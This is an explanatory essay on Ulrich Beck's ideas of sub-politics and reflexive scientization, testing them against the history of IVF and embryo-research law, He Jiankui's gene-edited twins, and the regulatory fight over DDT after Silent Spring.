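# Sub-politics and reflexive scientization in the governance of technology

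## What Beck meant by sub-politics and reflexive scientization

Sub-politics and reflexive scientization are concepts in the sociology of technology that the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) set out in *Risikogesellschaft* (1986). Sub-politics means decisions that change how a whole society lives but are made outside parliament and government, above all in firms, laboratories and professions. Reflexive scientization means a phase in which scientists study the risks and errors that science itself produced, and the public criticises science for them. Together, they describe who decides about new technology and how anyone finds out when it does harm. Page numbers refer to Mark Ritter's English translation, *Risk Society* (1992).

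### Beck and his book

Beck came from Stolp, now Słupsk in Poland, and grew up in Hanover. According to Times Higher Education's *Ulrich Beck, 1944-2015* (2015), he began a law degree at Freiburg, moved to Munich in 1966 to study sociology, politics, philosophy and psychology, and finished his doctorate in 1972. He then held chairs at Münster and Bamberg. The University of Bamberg's *In Remembrance of Ulrich Beck* describes him as central to building up its sociology programme. He later taught in Munich and at the London School of Economics.

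*Risikogesellschaft* appeared in the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which made it seem prescient, as Social Science Space's *The Author of Risk Society* (2015) remarks. It sold about 60,000 copies in five years. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, the sociologists who introduced the English edition, knew of very few post-war works of social science that had sold as well, and most of those were textbooks. Fox News (2015) reported 35 translations.

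Beck says in the preface that the book's argument does not follow the lines of empirical social research, and on page 9 he calls it projective social theory "without any methodological safeguards". He compares himself to an observer in the early nineteenth century trying to make out the industrial age while feudal farming still predominates. His illustrations come largely from West Germany in the 1970s and early 1980s: nuclear reprocessing plants, dying forests, chemicals in food, and the first wave of microelectronics. One critique, *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, argues that Beck draws on a narrow range of examples and overlooks the ways in which old inequalities persist. Its main target is a separate claim, about how risks fall on rich and poor, but its criticism of his examples also applies here and is a good reason to treat what follows as a set of hypotheses.

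Both concepts belong to Beck's larger thesis of reflexive modernization. In the nineteenth century, modernization dissolved feudal society and produced industrial society. Beck claims on page 10 that the same process is now dissolving industrial society. This happens without a revolution or an election. Factories, clinics and universities carry on as before, and their success produces a growing number of side effects that the institutions of industrial society cannot absorb.

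Beck uses "reflexive" to mean that a society runs into the results of its own actions, whether or not anyone has reflected on them. *A reflexive look at reflexivity in environmental sociology* (2016), a review of how researchers use the term, calls this sense "self-confrontation" and distinguishes it from "reflection", the sense that the British sociologist Anthony Giddens stresses in a parallel theory. The review's example of self-confrontation is a nuclear accident, which people have to deal with whatever they used to think about nuclear power.

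In Beck's view, success is so disruptive because industrial society was only ever half modern. It announced general principles but exempted parts of itself from them. On page 14 he gives two relevant exemptions. Scientists were supposed to doubt everything except the foundations and consequences of their own work, and everything needed the consent of the governed except what business, science and technology did to them. Sub-politics grows out of the exemption from consent, and reflexive scientization begins when the exemption from doubt breaks down.

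### Sub-politics

Beck's argument starts on page 183 with what he calls the divided citizen. As a *citoyen*, the French word for a member of the political community, a person votes, joins parties and expects those in power to act lawfully and with consent. As a *bourgeois*, the same person pursues private interests at work and in business. If an engineer votes on Sunday in an election about pensions and goes back on Monday to designing a machine that will abolish an entire trade, only the vote counts as politics.

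That classification has large consequences because much of the power to shape society lies in decisions classed as non-political. Industrial society puts some decisions under parliamentary rules and leaves others to firms' freedom to invest and scientists' freedom to inquire. Firms and scientists use these freedoms to seek profits or results, without trying to govern anyone, yet they "turn over the conditions of everyday life" (p. 184) in the process.

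Legitimation is the process by which those affected by a decision come to have reason to accept it. It normally takes the form of a vote, a law or a public justification. Beck argues that for technology, "faith in progress replaces voting" (p. 214). In his account, people agreed in advance to goals that nobody had named and consequences that nobody knew.

Beck does not think people were foolish to equate technical progress with social progress. In West Germany after 1945, growth and new machinery visibly rebuilt the country and put former luxuries within ordinary people's reach, and the extent of innovation seemed calculable. But he argues on pages 201 and 202 that equating the two let people treat lost skills, lost jobs and damaged health as "social consequences", to be argued about separately and afterwards, so that the technology itself was never questioned. Employers and trade unions,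 who both accepted the technology, argued over the consequences, and the state dealt with the damage.

From the 1970s this arrangement broke down. The welfare state had largely been built and no longer inspired people, while the possible effects of new technology grew beyond what the old bargain covered. A reactor or a chemical plant affects people who neither work there nor own shares in it. In the disputes over nuclear power, protesters therefore faced the state directly, while unions and employers sat in what Beck called the "spectators' gallery". Many of the people giving warnings were now physicists, physicians and geneticists, who were hard to dismiss as enemies of science.

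The change in opinion did not change who decides, and Beck uses the term sub-politics for this situation. Technical and economic development is no longer non-political, because its effects are too large and too contested, but it is not politics either, because no electorate or parliament controls it. Beck calls it a third thing, a hybrid in which "the scope of the social changes precipitated varies inversely with their legitimation" (p. 186). He repeats the formula on page 203 and adds, with genetic engineering as his example, that the loss of faith does not reduce the power to push technology through. Hearings take place, churches protest and scientists feel uneasy, but only after decisions that never went before a committee.

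Beck's formula that the bigger the change, the smaller its legitimation works better as a description of a mismatch than as a literal law. Beck's own word for it, on page 203, is "misproportion". Decisions with very large effects on society have much weaker backing than far smaller decisions that have to pass through a legislature. This claim is more modest than a law, and one can check it case by case. To support a law, Beck would need a measure of change and legitimation, or a series of cases in which one falls as the other rises, and he offers neither. A law would also face obvious counterexamples, such as the creation of a welfare state, an enormous social change that parliaments voted for.

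Beck also leaves a tension in his argument unresolved. On page 203 he says that public refusal makes no difference to the course of technology. Twenty pages later he says that firms that cannot justify themselves in public lose customers, and that managers find they must defend even details of production. Both claims can be true of different industries or different moments, but they lead to opposite expectations about whether criticism works. He adds to the difficulty by using "sub-politics" for protesters, courts and the press as well as for firms and laboratories. It is clearer to call pressure from the first three, which bypasses parties and parliament, "sub-politics from below".

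### Borrowed legitimacy

On pages 212 to 214, Beck considers the argument that firms' decisions inherit some legitimacy from the political system that permits them, because governments fund research, pass safety laws and answer to voters. He grants that the state controls research money and can write laws to soften undesirable effects. But he argues that firms have two advantages over the state, since they decide for themselves what to invest in and they alone put technology to use.

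The state therefore acts late, for several reasons. Decisions about technology are usually also investment decisions, which firms keep secret from competitors, so politicians hear of them only once they are settled. By then money is committed and has to earn a return, so anyone who points to side effects seems to be threatening capital, jobs and the government's own economic policy. The effects are also hard to estimate, and laws take years to write and enforce. Beck quotes the political scientist Martin Jänicke on this delay: today's problems stem from yesterday's investments and the innovations of the day before, while the counter-measures will come tomorrow and may start to work the day after. Parliament never votes on whether to have microelectronics, only, at most, on whether to subsidise the industry for the sake of the country's economic future.

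Yet voters hold politicians responsible for the side effects. A minister must explain the pollution, defend the industry and promise a remedy, even though a firm made the decision. Firms keep the power to decide and gain what Beck calls borrowed legitimacy. A critical public accepts their decisions only because politicians justify them afterwards, and politicians must do so again whenever doubt returns.

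If industry borrows its legitimacy from government, government ought to be able to withhold it. Beck partly recognises this. On page 227 he says that responsibility for side effects, which looks like a great misfortune for politicians, is also the key to their recovery, because an officially recognised risk gives them new grounds to intervene. He adds that risks divide business, since a clean-up that costs one company money opens a market for another, and a government can use that division to build a coalition. So on his account governments strongly tend to act late, but this isn't inevitable. The strength of the tendency depends on how much has already been spent and on whether government or industry needs the other more.

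### Primary and reflexive scientization

People question borrowed legitimacy only when they know about side effects, and many modern side effects are invisible. No one can taste a trace of dioxin or feel a small dose of radiation, so someone has to measure them. The argument about power is therefore incomplete without an argument about knowledge.

Primary scientization is the phase in which scientists apply science to nature, people and society without subjecting its own foundations and effects to scientific doubt. Beck dates it from the nineteenth century into the first half of the twentieth. Scientists criticise one another harshly within their disciplines, where any result could be overturned at any time, but they present the same results to the public as settled knowledge and dismiss laypeople who object as ignorant. Beck explains this double standard by noting that clients pay for knowledge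 and nobody would pay for well-argued self-doubt (p. 164). The arrangement is stable as long as scientists can blame disease and disaster on untamed nature or old superstition. When an application goes wrong, they treat the fault as a sign that the field needs more development, and deal with it among themselves.

In reflexive scientization that protection fails. Scientists now also have to explain the products of earlier science, and the public hears them disagree. According to Beck (p. 155), science is one of the causes of modern risks, supplies the means of defining them, and is a source of solutions. A movement against a chemical therefore needs chemists, because it has to fight expertise with other expertise. Its criticism then extends the reach of the science it opposes. Doubt, which had been a rule of method within science, becomes something anyone can use.

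Beck argues that science becomes more and more necessary, but less and less sufficient, for settling what is true (p. 156). When experts disagree, the people who use their findings must choose among them. This benefits citizens, who no longer have to take official assurances on trust. It also benefits ministries and companies, because the sciences become what Beck calls "self-service shops" (p. 173), where every well-funded customer can find a suitable argument. A group that dislikes a result can learn to counter it with a flood of objections to its method.

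Later writers have often kept only the optimistic part of Beck's account. In *Scientizing the world*, Marques, Macasaet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 296 publications from 1978 to 2022 that discuss "scientization". The word was rare in the 1980s but appeared in 161 publications in the 2010s. The reviewers found Beck's pair of terms mainly in work on policy, where authors use it to discuss democracy and citizen participation, and they describe reflexive scientization as opening decisions on risk to wider participation. That is one possible result, but Beck also expected what he called a feudalization of knowledge, in which political and economic interests decide which findings count.

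Other researchers doubt that science has become reflexive at all. *A reflexive look at reflexivity in environmental sociology* collects field studies, many by Brian Wynne and Alan Irwin, in which experts seldom questioned their own assumptions and dismissed well-founded objections from laypeople. Even when officials invited the public to take part, they rarely let it examine how the experts had framed the problem. This evidence counts against Beck if he is predicting that individual scientists will grow more self-critical. It counts much less against his claim on page 160 that scientists take up the risks of their own work when public pressure forces them to. A rival profession can expose a profession's errors even if many of its members are unreflective. The studies do weaken his hope, at the end of chapter 7, that science might reform itself from within.

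### Three possible futures

Beck ends the book with three directions in which the politics of technology could go. He says that they do not exclude one another.

Beck thinks the most probable path is to carry on as an industrial society. Supporters of this path, whom he finds in every party, argue that critics have attacked progress for two centuries without stopping it, that competition and unemployment leave little choice, and that engineers can later solve today's hazards at a profit. Beck objects that governments that follow this path give up their own power. Having promised not to interfere in production, they must deny risks that only such interference could reduce. When the forests die anyway and voters demand action, the government is seen to be restraining itself, as in the West German disputes over catalytic converters and motorway speed limits. On page 228, Beck warns that people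 who have watched democratic politicians fail in this way may turn against democratic rules themselves and ask for a strong leader. Writing as a German in 1986, he leaves the precedent of Hitler's rise unstated.

Another group would bring technology under parliamentary control. Their proposals included parliamentary checks on what companies develop, special "modernization parliaments" in which experts from several disciplines would examine and approve plans, and seats for citizens' groups in research planning. Another proposal was an ecological version of the welfare state, with insurance against damage to health from pollution and an easier burden of proof for victims. Beck shares the aim of holding the public debate before the money is spent, but he expects the method to create obstruction and bureaucracy and to give official scientists new authority. His deeper objection is that the plan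 assumes society can be directed from one place, whereas he holds that "modern society has no control center" (p. 231). Constitutional rights, independent courts, a free press and collective bargaining have each taken some power away from the top. He regards this dispersal as an achievement of democracy, and returning every decision about technology to parliament would undo it.

Beck prefers differential politics, in which politics has no single centre, and courts, media and protected critics keep firms and professions in check. He says strong courts and media are necessary but not sufficient, because outsiders often cannot recognise a risk without technical knowledge that only insiders have. To protect insiders, he calls on page 234 for a right to criticise within one's profession or company, to be fought for as workers fought for the right to strike, so that engineers could report the dangers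 they see. He also calls for rival assessments and for members of a profession to discuss its consequences among themselves. Doctors would have to oppose other doctors, and nuclear physicists other nuclear physicists, before outsiders could judge what was coming. Parliament would keep the more modest work of setting legal conditions, guarding rights and finding agreement.

This picture is attractive but sketchy, and Beck admits on page 235 that the forums in which scientists would debate risks in advance have yet to be worked out. A more serious problem is that most of the checks he lists only produce information. A protected engineer can warn that a design is dangerous, and a newspaper can print the warning, but of the institutions he names only a court can order anyone to stop, and a court needs a law to apply. Parliament would have to write that law, as well as the protection for the engineer.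 Differential politics therefore depends on the legislature more than Beck acknowledges, and it offers no clear response to a company that agrees the warning is serious but goes ahead anyway.

### Five questions for any technology

Beck's argument is too general to confirm or refute as a whole, but it raises questions about a fertility clinic, a pesticide manufacturer or an AI company that can be answered from the record.

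1. Who decided? Sub-politics is at work where the effective choice lay with a firm, a laboratory or a profession, even if a minister announced or defended it later.

2. Could the public speak before the decision or only after it? Beck's complaint, on pages 208 and 229, is that debate starts once a technique is in use or the investment made, when refusal has become expensive.

3. Who produced the evidence of harm, and were they free to publish it? The people best placed to see a danger often work for those who would lose by its discovery.

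4. Did criticism change the causes of the harm or only treat its symptoms? Page 178 follows a chain of symptom treatment. A chemical plant makes toxic waste, the waste goes to a dump, the dump contaminates groundwater, the waterworks adds purifying agents, and patients take medicine for what the agents do to them. Someone earns money at every stage, and the plant never changes its process.

5. Could anyone reverse the decision? People make mistakes, so Beck wants technologies that leave room to correct them. Nuclear power is his counterexample, since its waste has to be guarded for so long that no one can be sure the words on the warning signs will keep their meaning.

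## Test-tube babies and the power of the clinic

On pages 204 to 212, Beck applies his argument to medicine, which he calls an extreme case. He thought no other profession had so much power to change how people live without asking them, so medicine should fit his theory best. His main example was in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and transfer the embryos to the uterus. IVF was a few years old when he wrote, and his claims about it can now be checked against four decades of law and practice.

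### Why doctors need no parliament

Beck starts from the effects of medicine. Doctors aim at health, but their work has also changed how long people live and what they die of. By his figures, acute illness killed 40 of every 100 patients at the start of the twentieth century and one in 100 by 1980, while the share who died of chronic illness rose from 46 to over 80 per cent. Doctors' ability to diagnose illness had advanced faster than their ability to cure it, and many more people now lived for years as patients, a change no one had voted for.

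He traces this power to the clinic, by which he means roughly the research hospital. He argues on page 209 that to shape society by itself, a profession needs its own access to research, control over what newcomers learn, and institutions that it runs, where it can apply the results. Most professions lack at least one of these. Nurses and social workers do not control research, social scientists seldom get to apply their findings, and engineers work to standards that an employer sets. Doctors have all three, so a team can develop a treatment, teach it to juniors and use it on patients in one building, under rules that other doctors wrote. Even in a malpractice case, only doctors can tell the judge what competent medical practice would have been.

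A government that wanted to change family life would have to use laws, money or information, which work slowly and give people time to object, whereas a doctor acts on the patient directly. Beck argues that in the clinic the same people make the rules and carry them out, as if a parliament and a government had merged (p. 209). The public therefore learns of new techniques only after doctors have started using them. Early critics can only speculate, because no one can study a technique's consequences before it has been used. If they wait for evidence, the technique has become routine by the time they have it. Beck compares this to a parliament that debates its laws after they have taken effect (p. 208).

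Doctors need not be wicked or even ambitious for this to happen, and more scrupulous people in the same posts would probably do much the same work. Beck compares treating the matter as one of scientific ethics to reducing the power of monarchy to the morals of the royal family (p. 207). The researchers are mostly salaried employees whom a hospital can dismiss and whose superiors check their work. They advance by contributing to medical progress as their colleagues define it, and their job does not include considering what their results do to kinship or inheritance. A small group with little personal influence can thus cause an upheaval that none of its members planned (p. 212).

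Beck's account gives too little attention to patients. Doctors cannot carry out IVF without couples who want it, and Beck himself says that the technique began with infertile women's strong wish for children. Although each of those women agreed to her own treatment, no one agreed to the cumulative result, such as stores of frozen embryos and new kinds of parenthood. His argument holds because of that distinction, but it also means that the clinic is less closed than he makes it sound, since patients could stop a treatment by refusing it.

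### From one birth to more than ten million

Min Chueh Chang, a reproductive biologist, bred live rabbits from eggs fertilised outside the body in 1959. The British physiologist Robert Edwards began work on human eggs in the 1960s and later worked with the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe. In 1971 the Medical Research Council, which distributes public research money in Britain, declined to support them, and they continued with private funds. A team in Melbourne achieved a pregnancy in 1973 that lasted less than a week. Steptoe and Edwards reported another in 1976, but the embryo had implanted outside the uterus. Louise Brown was born on 25 July 1978. *Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, a medical review, recounts that Edwards won the Nobel Prize in 2010.

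Beck's question about who decided applies here. No minister chose IVF and no parliament voted on it. The one public body that judged the project in advance refused to fund it, but the work went ahead, which fits Beck's view that indirect levers such as funding are too weak to steer research.

The history fits less well with Beck's picture of employees quietly doing normal work. *From Embryos to Adults*, a review of the health of children conceived by IVF, describes the early procedure as a "maverick technology" that met with scepticism and grave concern. In West Germany, Siegfried Trotnow's team at the University Hospital in Erlangen delivered the country's first IVF baby, Oliver, on 16 April 1982. According to DW's *Test-tube adult* (2012), Trotnow met considerable resistance from other experts in his field. So the profession was not united either. One willing hospital was enough to introduce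 IVF, which arguably makes the lack of any public decision more striking than Beck claimed.

Beck writes that expert commissions were still drafting their reports while the number of test-tube babies grew, with more than 70 births in Germany alone from 1978 to 1982 and over 500 by early 1984 (p. 207). These figures need correcting. The first German birth was in April 1982, so a count of German births cannot start in 1978. The later figure also looks too high. Trotnow, Kniewald and colleagues (1985), in *Experiences with the first 100 consecutive pregnancies achieved after in vitro fertilization*, reported that Erlangen, the pioneering German clinic, had reached 100 clinical pregnancies by 31 March 1985. Other German clinics offered IVF by then, but they would have needed several times Erlangen's output to bring the total to 500 births. Perhaps Beck's count included births abroad.

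He was right about the speed, though. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports an estimate of 10 to 13 million births in the forty years after 1978. Germany alone had more than 120 clinics by 2012, which carried out around 50,000 treatments a year.

*From Embryos to Adults* says that healthy births in the late 1970s quickly turned fear into enthusiasm. People had feared that the babies would be ill, so seeing healthy ones was a good reason to change their minds, though Beck would see an accomplished fact producing its own approval. The births were a weaker reason to stop worrying about the status of embryos, because a baby's health proves nothing about that either way.

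Even the reassurance about health was provisional, because nobody could examine a middle-aged person conceived by IVF until the 2020s. Both medical reviews are about whether handling embryos in the laboratory affects health much later in life. This is a mild form of reflexive scientization, in which reproductive scientists investigate the effects of their own field's technique decades after its introduction. It supports Beck's point that the decisive evidence comes late, although the rabbit experiments show that he went too far in calling everything before the first human use speculation.

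Beck also foresaw embryo banks, motherhood without a male partner, and genetic tests that an embryo would have to pass before transfer. All are now established practice in many countries.

### Two parliaments, two answers

The British government appointed a committee of inquiry in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on research with embryos. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have ended research on human embryos. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available. In April 1990, however, the Commons backed research by 364 votes to 193.

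The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. Its chair, deputy chair and at least half of its members must come from outside those two fields. Beck had described a profession that was its own parliament and government, but the Act put outsiders in charge of regulating it.

Germany passed its Embryo Protection Act in the same year and took the opposite approach. According to *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland*, the act prohibits surrogacy, egg donation and the creation of embryos for research, and limits doctors to transferring three embryos per cycle. *The Evolution of Legislation in the Field of Medically Assisted Reproduction* lists further bans in the act on trading in embryos, choosing a child's sex, cloning, and making chimeras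 and hybrids.

Both acts came twelve years after Louise Brown's birth, so Beck was right that legislatures act late. But if the clinic had settled the matter, the same technique should have led to much the same law in both countries. Instead, Britain licensed research that Germany made a criminal offence, and the 1985 vote suggests that Britain might easily have ended up closer to Germany's position.

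Neither parliament banned IVF itself, which is the best point in Beck's favour. The basic technique never faced a yes-or-no vote, and by 1990 a ban would have denied thousands of waiting couples a treatment that others had already received. Still, there is little sign that a majority in either country wanted a ban, so the absence of one does not show that the parliaments were unable to impose it. German legislators did object to embryo research and egg donation, and for decades their prohibitions limited what German clinics could offer.

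Women can get around those prohibitions by having the procedure in a country that permits it and coming home to give birth. *Lifting the veil of secrecy* examines the outcomes of egg-donation pregnancies in Germany, where no clinic may legally arrange one. A national parliament has much less control over patients who can afford to travel than over its own clinics.

Beck's description still fits areas that German law doesn't cover. The act has no specific rules for surplus embryos, and the medical profession's own guidelines, issued by the German Medical Association, govern when clinics may use donor sperm or freeze embryos. Doctors also sometimes act before the law is clear. A Berlin doctor tested embryos for genetic disorders, reported the tests to prosecutors, and won an acquittal at the Federal Court of Justice in 2010 because the act did not clearly forbid them. This forced the Bundestag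 to respond, and in 2011 it permitted such tests only in exceptional cases, allowing less than the court had.

### A limit ahead of the science

The British limit on research fits Beck's account worst. According to the HFEA, the 1990 act allows research on an embryo for 14 days or until the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, whichever comes first. Warnock wanted a number because a regulator can enforce one. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

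Nobody could have broken the rule at the time. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, points out that for most of its existence it made no practical difference, because embryos survived in the laboratory for only about seven days. Parliament had for once legislated in advance, and Beck's reasoning helps to explain how. He thought governments act late because money, jobs and reputations already depend on the thing they might forbid. In 1990 no one's livelihood depended on keeping an embryo alive in a dish for three weeks, so it was easy to forbid.

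Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics in Oslo, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026) that the ban on longer embryo culture barely restricted scientists when they accepted it, and that they began asking for a longer limit once longer cultures looked feasible. She suggests that the rule may have been only a symbol to reassure the public that some things were off limits. Calls for reform have grown since several groups kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, which supports her argument.

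Whatever its effect in 1990, the rule now constrains researchers. In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, noted that laboratories destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, and no longer because the embryos would die anyway. Scientists who want the limit loosened have to persuade Parliament.

They have not managed that quickly. The regulator began speaking publicly about concrete reforms in 2020, and in *Modernising fertility law* it welcomed successive ministers' acknowledgement of the need for change. In 2024 it recommended extending the embryo research limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed 30 days, which would let researchers study how the neural tube closes and how organs begin to form.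 Researchers would have to justify the time limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it as a licence condition.

In Beck's examples, slow legislation helps whoever is already using a technology. Here it holds researchers back, because the law prohibits their work until Parliament changes it. A legislature can therefore be slow without being powerless, though Beck tends to conflate the two. How much the delay matters depends on what people are allowed to do in the meantime.

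The legal definition of an embryo affects research on stem-cell-based embryo models, which scientists grow from human stem cells to imitate an early embryo. The models fall outside the British act, so researchers there may go ahead, guided only by a voluntary code of practice from 2024. According to the Nuffield Council, a legal interpretation that treats the models as embryos has effectively halted the work in Australia.

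The public has also had a small say before the event. The Nuffield Council's review included a citizens' summit of about 110 people. Norah Fogarty, a stem cell and embryo researcher at King's College London, welcomed this and called the limit an ethical question for society, not a scientific one. Fogarty cited a survey in which only 12 per cent of respondents felt the public was involved in decisions about science and technology.

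Smajdor is not satisfied, because participants learned about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from it. Smajdor recalls that scientists once promised cures for all kinds of diseases from embryonic stem cells. This serious objection is close to Beck's worry that the public depends on experts to know what experts do. But the new limit is not an accomplished fact, because Parliament can still decline to adopt it. In a speech on the special status of the embryo, Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, said that scientific possibility was not a sufficient reason to change the law.

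### Gene-edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that a team in Shenzhen had edited. The girls' father had HIV, and the team had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls may pass the changes on to their own children. The public could discuss the editing only after the girls were born.

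So far, the case is a pure example of Beck's accomplished fact. The rules were also as weak as he would have predicted. Chinese health regulations of 2003 already barred clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors had to use the law against practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court found that He Jiankui's team had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. China did not make it a crime to implant edited embryos until 2021.

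Other hospitals took up IVF after Louise Brown's birth, but no chain of clinics opened to repeat the Shenzhen experiment. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned it within days, and the twins' birth led to a prison sentence and a new criminal offence. Evidently, a procedure does not win acceptance just because someone has carried it out. IVF gave infertile couples children they could not otherwise have had, and the babies looked healthy. The Shenzhen team exposed children to unknown genetic risks to protect them from an infection that doctors could already prevent by other means.

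He Jiankui is also a poor example of Beck's blameless employee. His experiment was secret and broke existing rules, and personal ambition was plainly one of the motives. Beck's theory is about changes that come out of ordinary work, but the profession treated this one as a scandal.

The companies that now hope to edit embryos are working openly. In October 2025, Preventive, a San Francisco firm, announced that it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that is testing a method for repairing disease-causing genes. Cathy Tie founded the company and is its chief executive.

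In the United States, legislators acted before embryo editing reached clinics. Since the end of 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. This prevents clinics from offering the technique legally, but it does not restrict privately funded laboratory work, and a spending clause is easier to drop than a criminal statute. A firm could also go to a country with looser rules, as German patients do for donated eggs.

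If Congress reconsiders, its decision will depend heavily on the evidence of safety. Origin Genomics aims to show that the benefits of its technique outweigh the risks, so some of that evidence would come from a company with a product to sell.

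## Pesticides and the scientists who criticised them

Beck took his main example of reflexive scientization from the movement against hazards that people cannot see, such as pesticide residues in milk. He names Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) as a book he particularly had in mind. The dispute over the insecticide DDT that followed the book lasted ten years and ended in a ban. A later dispute, over the weedkiller glyphosate, is still going on and is a harder test of his argument because expert bodies have stayed divided.

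### How protest came to need science

On pages 158 to 163, Beck describes what happens when scientists in one field encounter the products of another. Chemists develop an insecticide that works, and some years later a fish biologist, who unlike them has no stake in the reputation of insecticides, finds it in a lake. Beck says such discoveries provoke disputes between professions (p. 160), because each has its own problems and research money to defend and few scruples about attacking another's methods.

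Left to themselves, the rival professions reach a deadlock, and Beck expects only public protest to break it. Such protest was easy to dismiss until it drew on science. Conservation societies are as old as industry, but they used to make limited demands, such as protecting a wood or a rare species, and their opponents could call them backward. Beck credits American biologists with changing this (p. 162). They explained in plain language that scattered losses were effects of industrial production in general. Protest then turned to threats that laypeople could not detect and that might appear only in the next generation.

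The remedies also come from science. The sociologist Peter Weingart, whom Beck quotes on page 163, remarked that muesli-eaters with natural-fibre bags were really the forerunners of a more thorough scientization of nature, because the ecologists' demands rested on the newest physics, biology and computer simulation.

### Carson, the manufacturers and the president's scientists

DDT became popular because it was cheap, killed many kinds of insect and kept working long after spraying. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), about 1.35 billion pounds of it were used in the United States in the thirty years before the ban. Some scientists had warned of its hazards as early as the mid-1940s, without much effect.

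Manufacturers largely decided which pesticides went on sale. *Use of Pesticides* (1963), a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee, explains that the Department of Agriculture registered pesticides on the basis of data from the manufacturers. If the department refused a product, the manufacturer could insist in writing, and the department then had to register it "under protest". Buyers could not learn this from the label. This is a clear case of sub-politics, because the law gave the final decision to the firm.

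Carson was a marine biologist who had worked for the US Fish and Wildlife Service. For Silent Spring she gathered published studies, government reports and letters from researchers, but did no experiments of her own. Her list of sources ran to more than fifty pages. Her evidence on wildlife was strong, because field biologists had counted the dead birds and fish and measured the pesticide residues in them. Her chapters on human cancer were more speculative and relied on animal experiments and individual cases. She asked for restraint and more use of pests' natural enemies, but did not call for a ban on all insecticides.

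Before *Silent Spring* was published, Velsicol, which made two of the insecticides that Carson criticised, warned her publisher that it might sue. Monsanto published a parody, *The Desolate Year*, about an America overrun by insects, and Robert White-Stevens, a biochemist at American Cyanamid, said on television that following Carson would mean a return to the Dark Ages. The industry also had real evidence of larger harvests, of malaria and typhus under control, and of workers who had handled DDT for years without obvious harm. But Carson had written about dying robins and small doses over a lifetime, and figures on harvests and acute poisoning have little bearing on either.

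The Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds* recounts that President Kennedy asked his science advisers to examine Carson's claims after he read excerpts in the *New Yorker*. Their report, published in May 1963, drew on several of the field cases Carson had used. At Clear Lake in California, the water held 0.02 parts per million of TDE, a close relative of DDT. The plankton held 5 parts per million, the fat of the fish held hundreds or thousands, and the grebes that ate the fish died. In Wisconsin and Michigan, robins died after eating earthworms that had fed on the leaves of sprayed elms.

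The President's Science Advisory Committee had much less evidence on human health. Americans with no exposure at work carried an average of 12 parts per million of DDT and its breakdown products in their fat. In one small study, volunteers had taken up to 35 milligrams of DDT a day, and observers noticed no ill effects over 18 months. The panel did not think this settled the question of safety, even for DDT. It found that officials had good evidence for judging whether a pesticide worked but weaker evidence for judging whether it was safe. The government had set legal limits for dieldrin and three other insecticides in food, although no experiment had found a dose that had no effect on animals. The Harvard Crimson highlighted the finding that the effects of small doses over long periods were largely unknown.

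The panel still concluded that pesticide use had to continue. It agreed with Carson about wildlife and about how little anyone knew, and with the manufacturers about the benefits. The timing supports Beck's view that scientists take up such risks under outside pressure. The panel cited the loss of almost a whole year's young salmon in Canada's Miramichi River, which happened in 1954. That information had been available for eight years before Carson's bestseller and a question from the president brought the issue to the White House.

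### One hearing, two conclusions

In 1967, a group of scientists and a lawyer on Long Island founded the Environmental Defense Fund to fight DDT in the courts. Their work is a good example of what Beck calls "advocacy science", in which experts use scientific methods to support a cause. In January 1971, under a court order the group had won, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued notices cancelling all remaining DDT registrations. Thirty-one companies demanded a hearing. It lasted seven months, and 125 expert witnesses testified.

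The hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, then recommended that the cancellations be withdrawn. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, personally reviewed the case and overruled Sweeney on 14 June 1972 (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). The ban covered nearly all uses on crops, but not public health uses or exports.

Ruckelshaus set out the evidence in his published opinion, EPA (1972). The evidence on birds was the strongest. Laboratory birds that ate DDT laid eggs with abnormally thin shells, and wild eggs collected after DDT came into wide use had thinner shells than older museum eggs. DDT's defenders objected that the laboratory doses were exaggerated and that the birds were under stress. Ruckelshaus was unimpressed by their chief witness on this point, a graduate student with limited training in statistics.

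A study sponsored by the National Cancer Institute fed 120 compounds to mice, and DDT was one of 11 that raised the number of tumours. The companies pointed to studies of workers and volunteers who had absorbed far more DDT than the public and remained well. Ruckelshaus replied that cancer takes too long to develop for those studies to have detected it, and that a proper comparison was nearly impossible because researchers could not find a population without DDT in its body. He called the possibility that DDT caused cancer "remote and unquantifiable" but thought it enough to require a clear public benefit from using DDT. He could not find one, since other insecticides would protect the cotton.

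Beck's claim that science becomes more necessary but less sufficient fits this hearing well. Neither side could have taken part without experts, yet two officials read the same 9,312 pages of transcript and reached opposite conclusions. Sweeney accepted that DDT passed up the food chain and could harm useful animals. He and Ruckelshaus differed mainly over how much proof of harm the law required for each use, and who had to supply it, so their disagreement does not show that the science was arbitrary. Beck says on page 166 that science has lost the truth as a schoolboy loses his milk money, which is too strong for a case in which the two officials agreed about so much of the chemistry and biology. The experts established the facts about DDT fairly well, but they could not say how much risk a society should take to grow cotton.

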